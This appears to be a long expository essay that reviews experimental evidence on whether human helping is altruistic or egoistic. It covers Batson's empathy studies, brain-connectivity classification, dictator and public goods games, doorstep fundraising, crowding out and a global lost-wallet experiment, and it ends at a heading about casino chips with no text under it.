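In 1997, Cialdini and four colleagues proposed instead that taking another person's perspective or feeling close to them blurs the boundary between that person and ourselves. If people who help are in some sense helping themselves, the distinction between altruism and egoism no longer applies.

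Cialdini's team measured this "oneness" by asking participants to choose the pair of circles that best represented their relationship with the other person, from seven pairs that overlapped to different degrees. Participants also rated how far they would use "we" to describe the two of them. In three studies, the team found that oneness accounted for the helping and that empathy had no effect of its own.

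In the same year, Batson and five colleagues replied that the studies had methodological problems. They ran two experiments designed to avoid these problems and again found that empathy increased helping.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more basic objection that the circles don't measure the right thing. Suppose Sophia saves money at 30 so that she can live comfortably at 70. She is being selfish because the woman of 70 will be Sophia herself, not merely someone like her. To show that helping Elaine is selfish in this way, Cialdini would need evidence that students believed they *were* Elaine. A student who picks two overlapping circles probably means that she feels close to Elaine, since believing that she existed in two bodies would be a delusion.

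Even if closeness explains helping better than empathy does, it doesn't follow that the motive for helping is egoistic. Parents feel close to their children, and this may be why they want the children to do well for the children's own sake.

### What the experiments leave open

Batson and Shaw justify their conclusion by quoting Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. They tentatively accept that empathy produces altruism until someone finds new evidence or a plausible new egoistic explanation. Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in their handbook chapter *Altruism*, argue that evolutionary theory has not given either side a convincing case, and are much more hopeful about experiments like Batson's.

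Ruling out selfish motives one by one is evidence of altruism only if the list of selfish motives is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in March 2025, adds one that Batson had not systematically tested. A student may have offered to befriend Janet because she believed that an all-knowing God, from whom sealed envelopes could not hide her decision, would punish her for refusing. This motive would be stronger if she thought that God punishes people more for ignoring someone they feel sorry for. The same belief could explain why participants tried hard on the difficult test, since God would know if they hadn't. Adeimantus raised much the same difficulty about Plato's just man. Psychologists could look for evidence of this motive, because it should not affect people who don't believe in such a God.

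An egoist can also combine several explanations, because each experiment removed one selfish benefit and left others in place. A student who could walk away from Elaine might still have felt guilty, and a student who could refuse Janet in secret might still have wanted to cheer herself up. Batson later wrote that no combination of the known egoistic explanations could account for all the results. That may be too strong, but an egoist who combines them has to suppose that whenever the experimenters removed one selfish motive, another maintained the effect of empathy, and this becomes less plausible with each further experiment.

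Batson and Shaw also answer the argument that egoism is the simpler view. If even some of the experiments show altruism, we need both selfish and altruistic motives to explain helping, so simplicity no longer favours a selfish explanation when someone comforts a friend or sends money to famine victims.

Habit or a wish to comply with a norm could also explain the results. Suppose a student grew up with the rule that you should help anyone you feel sorry for, and wants to follow it for its own sake. She would take Elaine's shocks even when she could leave, offer in secret to see Janet, and try hard on the difficult test. According to the encyclopedia, none of Batson's experiments were designed to rule out such explanations.

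Many of these experiments were also small, and psychologists have since found that a worrying number of small studies do not replicate. In 2018, William McAuliffe and three colleagues registered their plans in advance, tested the basic link between empathy and helping with 680 participants online, and found clear support for it. Their result makes it more credible that empathy leads people to help, but it doesn't show why, because egoists can accept the link too.

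Very young children are useful subjects because they probably know little about reputation or divine punishment. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy and their parents are not there. The children may have learned to help because adults rewarded them. But Warneken and Tomasello also found some evidence that rewarding children for helping makes them less inclined to help later, which would be surprising if they were helping only for rewards.

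### Telling motives apart by brain connectivity

In his experiments, Batson inferred motives from differences in behaviour. In a 2016 paper, the neuroscientist Grit Hein, the economist Ernst Fehr and three colleagues tried to tell motives apart when the behaviour was much the same. They analysed data from 34 people randomly assigned to two groups.

Each participant sat between two partners who were working with the experimenters. The 18 people in the empathy group repeatedly saw one partner receive painful shocks. The 16 in the reciprocity group saw one partner give up money to spare them shocks. In both groups the other partner did nothing special, and the two groups of participants received the same number of shocks. Each participant then lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly chose between more money for themselves and more money for one of the partners.

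People in both groups were more generous to the special partner than to the other one, by about the same amount. In a statistical comparison, the two experiences were about five times as likely to have had equal effects as different ones. An observer who knew only how much more generous each person had become could not have told which group the person was in.

General brain activity did not separate the groups either, so Hein and colleagues looked at connectivity, meaning how activity in one brain region affects activity in another. They studied the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum. For each person's choices involving one partner, they estimated seven numbers, four for the influence of one region on another and three for inputs from elsewhere. They then subtracted the same person's numbers for choices involving the other partner.

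Finally, they used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. For each person, they trained it on the other participants' data and then had it sort that person into one of the two groups. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

| Information about each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Increase in generosity towards the special partner | 41% |
| Activity in the three regions | 55.2% |
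| Increase in generosity, plus generosity towards the other partner | 64.2% |
| All seven connectivity numbers | 68.4% |
| The three most useful connectivity numbers | 77% |

An accuracy of 68.4 per cent means getting about 23 of the 34 people right. Accuracy rose to 77 per cent when Hein and colleagues kept only three of the seven numbers. It would probably be lower for new participants, because the researchers chose this version as the best after comparing versions with one to seven numbers.

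Behaviour also predicted the group better than the first row suggests. The people who were least generous to the other partner became more generous after seeing someone in pain, but not after receiving a favour. The most generous people showed the opposite pattern. Using a person's generosity to both partners to predict their group therefore raises the accuracy to 64.2 per cent, although the sample is too small to quite rule out chance. Connectivity did better than behaviour, but by less than the gap between 68.4 and 41 per cent implies.

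Hein and colleagues had to know which group each participant was in before they could interpret any of the brain data. They linked a strong connection between the insula and the striatum with reciprocity because it was stronger in people who had just received a favour. The connection alone does not show that it has to do with returning favours. Without the group labels, a program might have sorted the scans into two sets, but nobody could have identified which set corresponded to empathy.

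The labels record what happened to people, and the experimenters inferred the motives from that. Someone who has just received a favour may also feel relieved, or may simply like the person who did it. Participants in the reciprocity group liked the helpful partner more than the other one, and those who liked that partner most had the strongest connection from the insula to the striatum. This connection also contributed most to the classification, so the classifier may have detected liking as much as a wish to repay kindness.

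When participants gave to the partner who had done nothing special, their connectivity resembled that of people in the empathy group. This similarity doesn't establish that ordinary generosity comes from empathy, because the experimenters induced only two motives, and others, such as guilt or the wish to follow a norm, might produce the same pattern.

Calling the motive "empathy" doesn't answer Batson's question either. In the empathy group, the people who felt worst when they saw their partner in pain gave most often afterwards. Compassionate people would do that, and so would people who wanted to relieve their own distress. To train a classifier to tell these two motives apart, researchers would need scans from people whose ultimate desires they already knew.

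## Economic games: generosity, reluctance and mistakes

Economists usually study generosity by giving people cash and recording how much they give up for somebody else in a short game. The simplest of these is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. The two normally play once and never learn each other's names.

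Most dictators give away some of the money, although one who cared only about money would keep it all. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything. A newer analysis, *Taking games* (Flage, 2025), found an average of 27.5 per cent.

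These gifts seem to be good evidence that people care about strangers, because the recipient cannot pay the dictator back. Students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment also made consistent choices about how much to give as the price of giving varied. But small changes to the rules greatly change what dictators do, and some of these effects are hard to explain if dictators mainly want the recipient to have the money.

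### When dictators can also take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) studied nearly 200 people in the role of dictator. In the ordinary version, both players had $5 and the dictator had another $5 to share. About 71 per cent gave some of it away. Other dictators could also take money from the recipient. When they could take up to $1, 35 per cent gave something. When they could take all $5, only 10 per cent did.

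If a woman gives a stranger $2 because she wants him to be better off, or because she dislikes having more than he has, she should find taking his money even less attractive than giving him nothing. Being allowed to take it is therefore no reason for her to stop giving. Most of List's givers evidently gave for other reasons. Still, List found that many people stopped short of the most selfish choice, whatever the rules allowed. In a version where both players had earned their money by working, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took.

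Nicholas Bardsley found a similar reversal in experiments published in 2008, and suspected that dictators were responding to the experiment itself. If an experimenter hands someone $10 and asks how much she would like to give away, giving something looks like the expected answer, but less so when the form also lists amounts to take. Engel's analysis originally showed no significant effect of the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014 and found that the option clearly reduced giving.

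The option to take money might also suggest to dictators that they are entitled to all of it. Experimenters in Denmark tested this on adults from the general population by making clear at the start who was entitled to what. The option to take still made people less likely to give.

Dictators also behave differently when the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take. Flage analysed 39 experiments with this version and found that dictators left recipients 35.5 per cent of the money, 8 percentage points more than dictators gave in the ordinary game. The gap was wider when the recipient was a charity. People seem reluctant to take what belongs to someone else, which is different from wanting to give. In another experiment, the possible final payoffs were the same for all dictators, but some had to take more to reach them. Those dictators tended to leave the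 recipient better off.

Most of these results fit the explanation that dictators judge an act by the alternatives available. Keeping everything is the meanest option in the ordinary game, but when a dictator can also take a stranger's money, leaving it alone is fairly decent. Sen's dinner guest, who would take one of two apples but not the last one, judged acts the same way. If this explanation is right, many dictators give in order not to be greedy, and the recipient's gain is partly a side effect.

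### Looking away and leaving quietly

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) asked 19 dictators to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or $5 each. Fourteen chose the equal split.

Another 32 dictators knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but not what the recipient would get. Half of them had the same payoffs as before, while for the other half the recipient's payoffs were swapped, so that A was better for both players. Dictators could click a button, for free, to find out which version they were playing. Fourteen of the 32 did not click. Of the 16 playing the original version, only six chose the equal split.

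A dictator who wants the recipient to do well has good reason to click. One who wants to avoid being *knowingly* unfair may prefer not to, so that she can take the $6 and tell herself that it may have been best for everyone. Dana and colleagues called this "moral wiggle room". Their groups were small, but Linh Vu and four colleagues (2023) combined similar experiments with a total of 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent of participants chose not to look, and that the chance to stay ignorant reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points.

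In 2006, Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes offered dictators a way out of the game. Each dictator first decided how to divide $10. Before the recipient heard anything, the experimenters offered the dictator $9 to leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never know about the game. About a third of dictators accepted.

Neither greed nor altruism explains paying to leave the game. A selfish dictator could have stayed and kept $10, while a kind one could have kept $9 and given the recipient the other dollar. The experimenters then tried a version in which recipients would never learn about the game even if the dictator stayed, because any gift would be added to their pay for another task. Only one of 24 dictators paid to leave. Those who left in the first version had apparently wanted to avoid disappointing someone who knew what they could have given. Some may have wanted to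 spare the recipient's feelings as well as their own, although a dollar would probably have pleased the recipient more than not knowing.

### Hiding from the experimenter

A dictator who is anonymous to the recipient may still care what the experimenter thinks. Elizabeth Hoffman and three colleagues (1994) tried to remove this motive with envelopes. Most of the envelopes contained ten one-dollar notes and ten blank slips, but a few contained only blank slips. Each dictator went behind a cardboard screen, took out any ten pieces of paper, sealed the envelope and handed it in. The sealed envelopes were all equally thick, and an experimenter who later found no money in one could not be sure that the dictator had kept any. About two-thirds of the dictators left nothing for the recipient. Across this and a later study, such procedures cut giving by about half.

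This suggests that many dictators give to look good to the experimenter. But people who see an experimenter take such elaborate steps to hide their choices may conclude that keeping the money is normal. In 2012, Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder used a procedure that changed only whether the experimenter could link decisions to names. They found no significant effect on giving in the dictator game or in two other games. The effect of hiding choices from the experimenter therefore seems to depend on the procedure used.

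### The public goods game

Players in the dictator game may have mixed motives, but they almost certainly understand that each dollar they give costs them a dollar. Players in the public goods game can more easily misunderstand how giving affects their own earnings.

In a common version, four players start with 20 units of money each. Each player decides how many units to put into a shared pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. If *c* is Emma's contribution and *C* is the total from all four players, including her, she ends up with

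20 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*.

Each unit she contributes brings 0.4 units back to her, so it costs her 0.6. It also brings 0.4 units to each of the other three, or 1.2 between them.

| What the players do | Emma ends up with | Each of the others ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | 32 |
| The others contribute 20, Emma contributes nothing | 44 | 24 |
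| Only Emma contributes 20 | 8 | 28 |

The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but Emma always earns more in a single round by contributing nothing. Players typically start by contributing a substantial share of their money and contribute less over time.

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced the strategy method. Each player writes down how much she would contribute for each of 21 average contributions the others might make, from 0 to 20. About 60 per cent of people in such studies are "conditional cooperators", who put in more when the others do. Economists have often taken this as a sign that people want to be fair and will give up money to avoid earning more than the other players.

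### How mistakes imitate kindness

A selfish player earns the most by contributing nothing, so any mistake she makes will look like generosity. Suppose that four players in ten do not understand the game and contribute a random number of units between 0 and 20, while the other six understand it, want only money and so contribute nothing. The average contribution would be 4 units, or 20 per cent of what players start with, even though none of them cared about anyone else.

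Armstrong and Mindermann also proved this in the abstract, showing that an irrational agent with any goals can produce any behaviour if it makes the right errors. In the public goods game, the error is an ordinary one that experimenters can look for.

In 1995, Andreoni compared the standard game with one in which he paid players according to their rank. Whoever contributed least got 95 cents, the next lowest got 87 cents, and so on. The total prize money was fixed, so contributing could not make the group richer. Andreoni therefore attributed contributions in this version to confusion. He concluded that confusion and kindness were about equally important in the standard game. He also pointed out that his design was biased towards finding confusion, because a player who lowered her rank to let somebody else win would count as confused.

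Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced the other players with computers. Twenty students played ten rounds in ordinary groups of four, and each of another 32 played with three computers. These 32 knew their partners were computers and saw what the computers would contribute before choosing their own contribution. No other player could gain from what they put in, but they still contributed 28.6 per cent of their money, compared with 52.8 per cent in the groups of people. If people are equally confused in both conditions, confusion accounts for 54 per cent of the contributions in the ordinary game.

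Over the ten rounds, contributions fell from 46 to 14 per cent in the groups with computers, and from 62 to 51 per cent in the groups of people. The difference, which is attributed to kindness, grew from 16 percentage points in the first round to 37 in the last. On this calculation, players became less confused but no less kind. The usual explanation for the decline, that generous players give up when others don't reciprocate, would then be wrong. But Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the version with computers may have been easier to understand, in which case some of the 37 points are also due to confusion.

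### People who cooperate with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, asked whether conditional cooperation could be a mistake. They put each of 72 players in a group with three computers that contributed at random, told the players this, and had them fill in the 21 boxes. ZME Science reports that 21 per cent of players contributed nothing whatever the computers gave, and 50 per cent contributed more when the computers gave more. These shares are close to those in earlier studies in which the other group members were people.

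The players then took part in more games, some with computers and some with people. Those who contributed more to groups of computers also tended to contribute more to groups of people. Players who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and passing the usual questions about the rules did not guarantee that a player understood the game. In Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew explains that many conditional cooperators seem to think being generous will make them money.

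In the 2016 experiment, participants filled in the 21 boxes only for games with computers, so it could not show whether the same person would fill them in differently for games with people. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger study at the University of Lausanne, in which 845 participants filled in the boxes for both kinds of game. Before playing with computers, they had to click a button to confirm that they understood nobody else was in their group.

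| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Contributed nothing in any case | 10% | 17% |

A fair-minded person who understood the game would cooperate conditionally with people and give computers nothing. Only 7 per cent of participants did this, while 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both. Nearly a quarter of those who contributed to people gave the computers exactly the same amounts in all 21 boxes. The 7 per cent comes from a strict test, which someone who was generous to people but gave the computers a single unit would fail. But few participants can have failed that way, because the two averages are so close.

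The boxes themselves may encourage people to vary their answers, since someone who sees a separate box for each possible contribution might reasonably assume that her answers should differ. To test whether the form influenced people, the researchers filled in the boxes for some participants in advance. Of the 64 who started with zeros in every box, 58 per cent changed them to cooperate conditionally with the computers. Of the 64 who started with 20s, all but one contributed something to the computers.

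Confusion is one possible explanation for these results, but participants may also have cooperated by instinct or habit, without asking who benefits, or may not have believed that their partners were computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* replies that both of these explanations would also cast doubt on the results with people. If an instinct can misfire with computers, it can misfire with anonymous strangers the player will never meet, and someone who distrusts the instructions may just as well suspect that the "people" are computers. This is a good reply to anyone who uses contributions to measure concern for others, but it doesn't show that most players have misunderstood the payoffs.

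Better evidence of misunderstanding comes from what players learn during the game. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) put 616 participants into groups of four for nine rounds. After each round, some groups saw only what the others had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among players who saw only their earnings than among players who saw only the others' contributions. If cooperation declined because generous players were disappointed in the others, it should have declined faster among the players who could see what the others contributed.

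A player who understands the rules can work out her earnings from the group's contributions, so being shown her earnings too should make no difference. It is hard to explain why seeing earnings would matter so much unless many players were still learning that contributing loses money. However, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information, and concluded that simple learning cannot produce the pattern of contributions that economists attribute to conditional cooperators. It argued that confusion alone did not explain cooperation or its decline.

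### Explaining the game properly

If people contribute because they misunderstand the payoffs, they should contribute less once somebody explains them. Researchers in Munich tested this with 93 students in groups of three. Forty-eight read the standard instructions. The other 45 read an extra paragraph explaining why contributing nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did. They also read that contributing everything was best for the group, and that people who contributed more than the others would end up with less.

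| | Standard instructions | Selfish strategy explained |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Contributed nothing in any case | 13% | 18% |
| Average contribution in a single round, out of 20 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds, out of 20 | 9.1 | 7.5 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Many students still contributed just after reading how to be selfish, so it seems unlikely that a lack of instruction explains all the contributions.

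But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that, for the single round, they had a good chance of detecting a fall only if it was 3.8 units or more, about 40 per cent of the average contribution. To have the same chance of detecting the 1.2-unit fall they observed, they would have needed roughly 460 students in each group. The extra paragraph also did not significantly improve students' answers to questions about the rules. If it did not reduce their confusion, we would not expect it to change their contributions, even if they were contributing because they were confused.

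Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, took more care to ensure that participants understood the game, requiring them to answer ten questions correctly before they could start. Afterwards, only 2.5 per cent in one experiment and 4 per cent in another failed a test of their understanding. Participants still contributed when they played with computers, and Wang and colleagues suggested that these participants were mainly following social norms. The researchers concluded that people contribute to groups of people because of social preferences, and that economists are right to assume that choices reveal motives.

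Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, objected that this test of understanding was too easy, because it gave participants the others' contributions and asked how much a player should then contribute to earn the most. Burton-Chellew's team had asked whether that amount depends on what the others contribute, which it does not. In Wang's second experiment, 74 per cent of participants got the Burton-Chellew team's question wrong, even after passing the ten questions. They may have thought that their own contribution could influence the others in the same round.

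Wang's team found no significant link between getting this question wrong and being a conditional cooperator. Strømland and colleagues reply that a sample of 72 is too small to find one. Only about 19 of the 72 can have answered correctly. If 40 per cent of those 19 were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 per cent of the rest, a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in three. Toke Fosgaard and two colleagues studied 2,042 people, about 40 per cent of whom got a question like Wang's wrong. They found that how people played was related to whether they had understood.

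In a separate reply, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) pointed out that Wang's team had no comparison group with fewer questions, so the team could not show that the ten questions had removed any confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also found that some people don't realise that contributing nothing earns them the most, while others don't realise that contributing everything is best for the group. A generous player who makes the second mistake may look selfish, so correcting both mistakes could raise some contributions and lower others.

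The wording of the instructions also affects how much people contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment in which people contributed less to groups of computers when the instructions called contributions "donations" rather than "investments". People told that they are investing may well expect a profit.

In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't help us interpret the many earlier studies that did not minimise confusion.

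### Whether the benefit to others matters

Wang's explanation of why people contribute to computers also weakens the case that they contribute to other people out of concern for them. Computers have no welfare to improve. If a social norm is enough to make someone contribute to a computer, the same norm could make her contribute to strangers whether or not she cares about them.

A more direct test is to change how much good a contribution does. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, varied the financial incentives and found that conditional cooperators match the others' contributions only when doing so makes the group better off overall. If each unit in the pot pays 0.2 units to each of four players, the group gets back only 0.8 units for every unit it puts in, so contributing loses money. Someone who wants equal earnings should still match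 the others, and someone who enjoys the act of giving can still enjoy it. Because conditional cooperators stop matching in this case, Fallucchi and colleagues think a social norm explains their behaviour better than confusion, dislike of inequality or warm glow.

This is the best evidence here that conditional cooperators notice the effects of their contributions. However, it may not rule out every kind of confusion, because a selfish player who thinks her own profit depends on whether the pot grows would also stop contributing when it shrinks.

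People seem to respond less to *how much* good they do. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) found that people who played only once did not contribute more when each unit they contributed paid more to everyone. This is surprising whether they cared about the others' earnings or their own, because a higher return gives the others more and makes contributing cheaper. Its authors doubt that the participants were confused, partly because only 2.8 per cent said they had not fully understood the task. But people who have misread the rules often don't know it, as shown by the participants who passed Wang's ten questions and then failed Burton-Chellew's.

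Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, rejected the idea that cooperation must come from either kindness or confusion. They added computer players that always cooperated, and varied what the human players knew about them. They found that people lean towards cooperating, but sometimes take a chance to earn more instead.

A norm of doing one's share in any worthwhile project would explain both why conditional cooperators stop contributing when the pot shrinks and why people do not give more when it grows faster. Someone who follows this norm for its own sake is neither confused nor selfish, but she is not an altruist either, because she would contribute just as much if she did not care what happened to the other three players.

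## Charitable giving, lost wallets and what people say

People who play economic games know they are in an experiment, which may affect how much they give. Economists have therefore also studied people answering the door or minding a reception desk who did not know they were being studied.

### A warning on the doorknob

Some people give to a fundraiser at the door because they want to, and others because they find it hard to say no. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) separated these motives by telling some households in advance that a fundraiser would visit. Between April and October 2008, their fundraisers visited 7,668 homes in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for a little-known hurricane research centre in another state.

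One group of households had no warning of the fundraiser's visit. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and a third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. Someone who likes giving should try to be at home, while someone who gives only because refusing is awkward should go out, ignore the bell or tick the box.

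The table combines the two charities and adjusts for differences in when, where and by whom the visits were made.

| Share of households that | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Fewer people answered the door after receiving the plain flyer, but the number who gave hardly changed. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that the flyer attracted some willing givers and deterred about as many reluctant ones. When the flyer included a box people could tick to avoid the visit, small gifts fell by almost half and larger gifts stayed about the same. People who wanted to support the charity but disliked talking to fundraisers could have given by post or online, but only one household did, sending $25.

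The evidence that people avoided the fundraisers is stronger than the evidence that giving fell. Before the adjustment, the share of households that gave to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9 per cent) than without a flyer (6.8 per cent). The adjustment is reasonable, because the researchers did not run every version in every period and people gave less in the autumn. But the adjusted fall is statistically significant only for the two charities combined.

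If the flyer had made the charities look less respectable, that would not explain why only small gifts fell. Householders might also have stayed away to avoid looking stingy, as some players did when they paid to leave the dictator game. This explanation fits less well with the 10 to 12 per cent who ticked the box, since the fundraiser and perhaps the neighbours could see the tick.

### The price of saying no

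To express this reluctance in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how payment affects whether people come to the door. They visited another 11,900 households with a five- or ten-minute survey that paid nothing, $5 or $10, and announced some of these visits with flyers. We can use the number of extra people who come to the door for a promised $10 to estimate, in dollars, the discomfort that keeps people away from a fundraiser.

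In their model, a person who meets the fundraiser and gives *g* dollars gets

the value she places on giving *g* − *g* − *S* × (10 − *g*).

The last term is the cost of social pressure, which is largest when she gives nothing and falls to zero at $10. The researchers chose $10 partly because many gifts were exactly that size. They then searched for the parameter values that best reproduced how many households opened the door, gave each amount, ticked the box and completed the survey.

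They estimated that refusing cost a person the equivalent of $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hurricane centre. Three-quarters of the people they approached placed no value on giving to these charities, and half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, a visit for the hospital left a household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10 and raised 24 cents after costs.

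These figures suggest that pressure makes people give only if they already place some value on giving. If the discomfort of refusing is equivalent to losing $3.75, and a $10 gift removes all of it, each dollar given removes only 37.5 cents' worth. Someone who placed no value on giving would do better to put up with the discomfort and keep her money. On this model, a woman who gives $5 must value even the last dollar she gives at about 62.5 cents, and relief from pressure makes up the difference.

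The model does not separate concern for patients from warm glow or prestige, although DellaVigna and colleagues think their estimates fit warm glow better. People who valued giving placed much less value on each additional dollar as the gift grew, whereas a hospital can presumably use a donor's fiftieth dollar about as well as her first. The researchers also warn that the same households may have had different reasons for supporting other charities. In a post for Oxford University Press (2012), they predicted similar results for telephone appeals and charity auctions, but not for letters, which are easier to ignore.

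### When somebody else gives more

Economists also test for warm glow by changing how much other people give. Suppose a donor has $46, and a foundation has already given $4 towards books for a child. The donor cares only about how much she keeps and how much the child gets. Out of the $50 available, she wants the child to have $30, so she gives $26. Now suppose the foundation gives $10 and she has only $40. The total is still $50, and she still wants the child to have $30, so she gives $20. The foundation's extra $6 has replaced exactly $6 of hers, which economists call complete crowding out.

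A donor who also enjoys giving should reduce her gift by less than $6, because the foundation's money gives her no warm glow. The prediction of complete crowding out holds only if the extra money comes from the donor, for example through a tax. If the foundation gives $6 more and she still has $46, there is more to share, so even a donor without warm glow would normally let the child have some of the increase.

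Most earlier experiments found incomplete crowding out, which researchers took as evidence that people give partly for the glow. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) showed that we can learn much less than this from a single measurement. Suppose a donor gives 80 cents less when she has a dollar less and somebody else gives a dollar more. She may care about both the child and the glow, or she may always give away 80 per cent of her money and ignore what anyone else gives.

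They solved this by measuring crowding out twice. When a child has few books, a donor who cares about the child has a strong reason to add more. As the child gets more books, each extra one matters less, but giving one is still pleasant. Someone with both motives should therefore respond less to other people's gifts when those gifts are already large.

They tested this on 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had been badly damaged by fire, and arranged for the American Red Cross to deliver books to the child straight after the fire. A foundation paid for some books and the student could pay for more. Nobody else was giving the children books. Each student made six decisions, which differed in how much money the student had and how much the foundation gave. The experimenters carried out one of them, chosen at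 random, and could not link decisions to names.

The students gave an average of $20.82 out of $40 or $46. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's money fell by the same amount, students gave 94 cents less for every dollar the foundation added, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding out. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, they gave only 77 cents less. The first measurement alone would have shown no sign of warm glow. The drop from 94 to 77 cents is less certain, since the main test gave a 7 per cent chance of a drop at least this large if there were no real decline.

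Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also estimated each student's motives from the six decisions. Thirty-seven seemed to care only about what the child received, 33 about both that and the act of giving, and eight only about the act of giving. The researchers could not classify the other seven. Six decisions are not many for sorting people into types. Seeing all six together may also have prompted students to adjust their gifts, although the researchers say there is little evidence that this affects average choices.

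The 37 students were preference altruists, but their gifts do not show whether they wanted the child to have books for the child's own sake. A student who felt guilty at the thought of a child with nothing to read would also value the foundation's money as much as her own, because either would relieve her guilt.

These students still look much more concerned for others than the Chicago householders. One likely reason is that each student could help a particular child who was getting no books from anyone else, while the householders could only add a few dollars to an institution's funds. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect their result to apply better to other humanitarian causes than to causes such as a donor's old university.

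### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Besides observing whether people donate their own money, researchers can test whether they return someone else's. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant told an employee at the counter of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried away.

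Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with a man's name and email address. Some also contained local currency ($13.45 in the United States). The researchers waited 100 days to see whether anyone would email the owner.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. The reporting rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries and was not statistically significantly lower in any country. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

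| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets reported in the three countries | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| Public's prediction | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Economists' prediction | 69% | 69% | 66% |

The public expected people to be less honest when there was more to gain. The economists did slightly better, but only 29 per cent of them predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money. Both groups also seem to have expected far too many people to return an empty wallet.

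Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the result, because security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference to the effect of the money. Employees also weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash, since more than 98 per cent of the money was still there when the researchers collected some of the wallets. In surveys, people did not expect a larger reward for returning more money.

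Concern for the owner cannot easily explain it either. Suppose a receptionist values a stranger's dollar half as much as her own. Adding $10 to the wallet makes keeping it worth $10 more to her, but returning it worth only $5 more. She should therefore be more tempted to keep a fuller wallet, unless she cares more about the stranger's money than her own.

Cohn and colleagues therefore suggest a second motive, that people do not want to see themselves as thieves. To separate the two motives, they handed in some wallets with $13.45 but without a key, which is useful only to its owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, and the researchers attribute this to concern for the owner.

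They tested the second motive with a survey in the same three countries, asking people how much keeping each kind of wallet would feel like stealing. Respondents said it would feel more like stealing when the wallet held more money, but whether it held a key made no reliable difference. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Cohn concluded that an honest self-image matters more to people than a short-term gain.

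The effect of the key is better evidence than the survey, because it changed what people did with real wallets, whereas the survey respondents only imagined having one. But an employee might have returned the key because she follows a rule about other people's property. Handling lost property may also be part of a receptionist's job, and she may take that duty more seriously when the wallet contains cash. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, adds that the man who handed in the wallet had just set an example by not keeping it. Someone who is alone when they find a wallet in the street has no such example.

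### Casino chips at a bus stop

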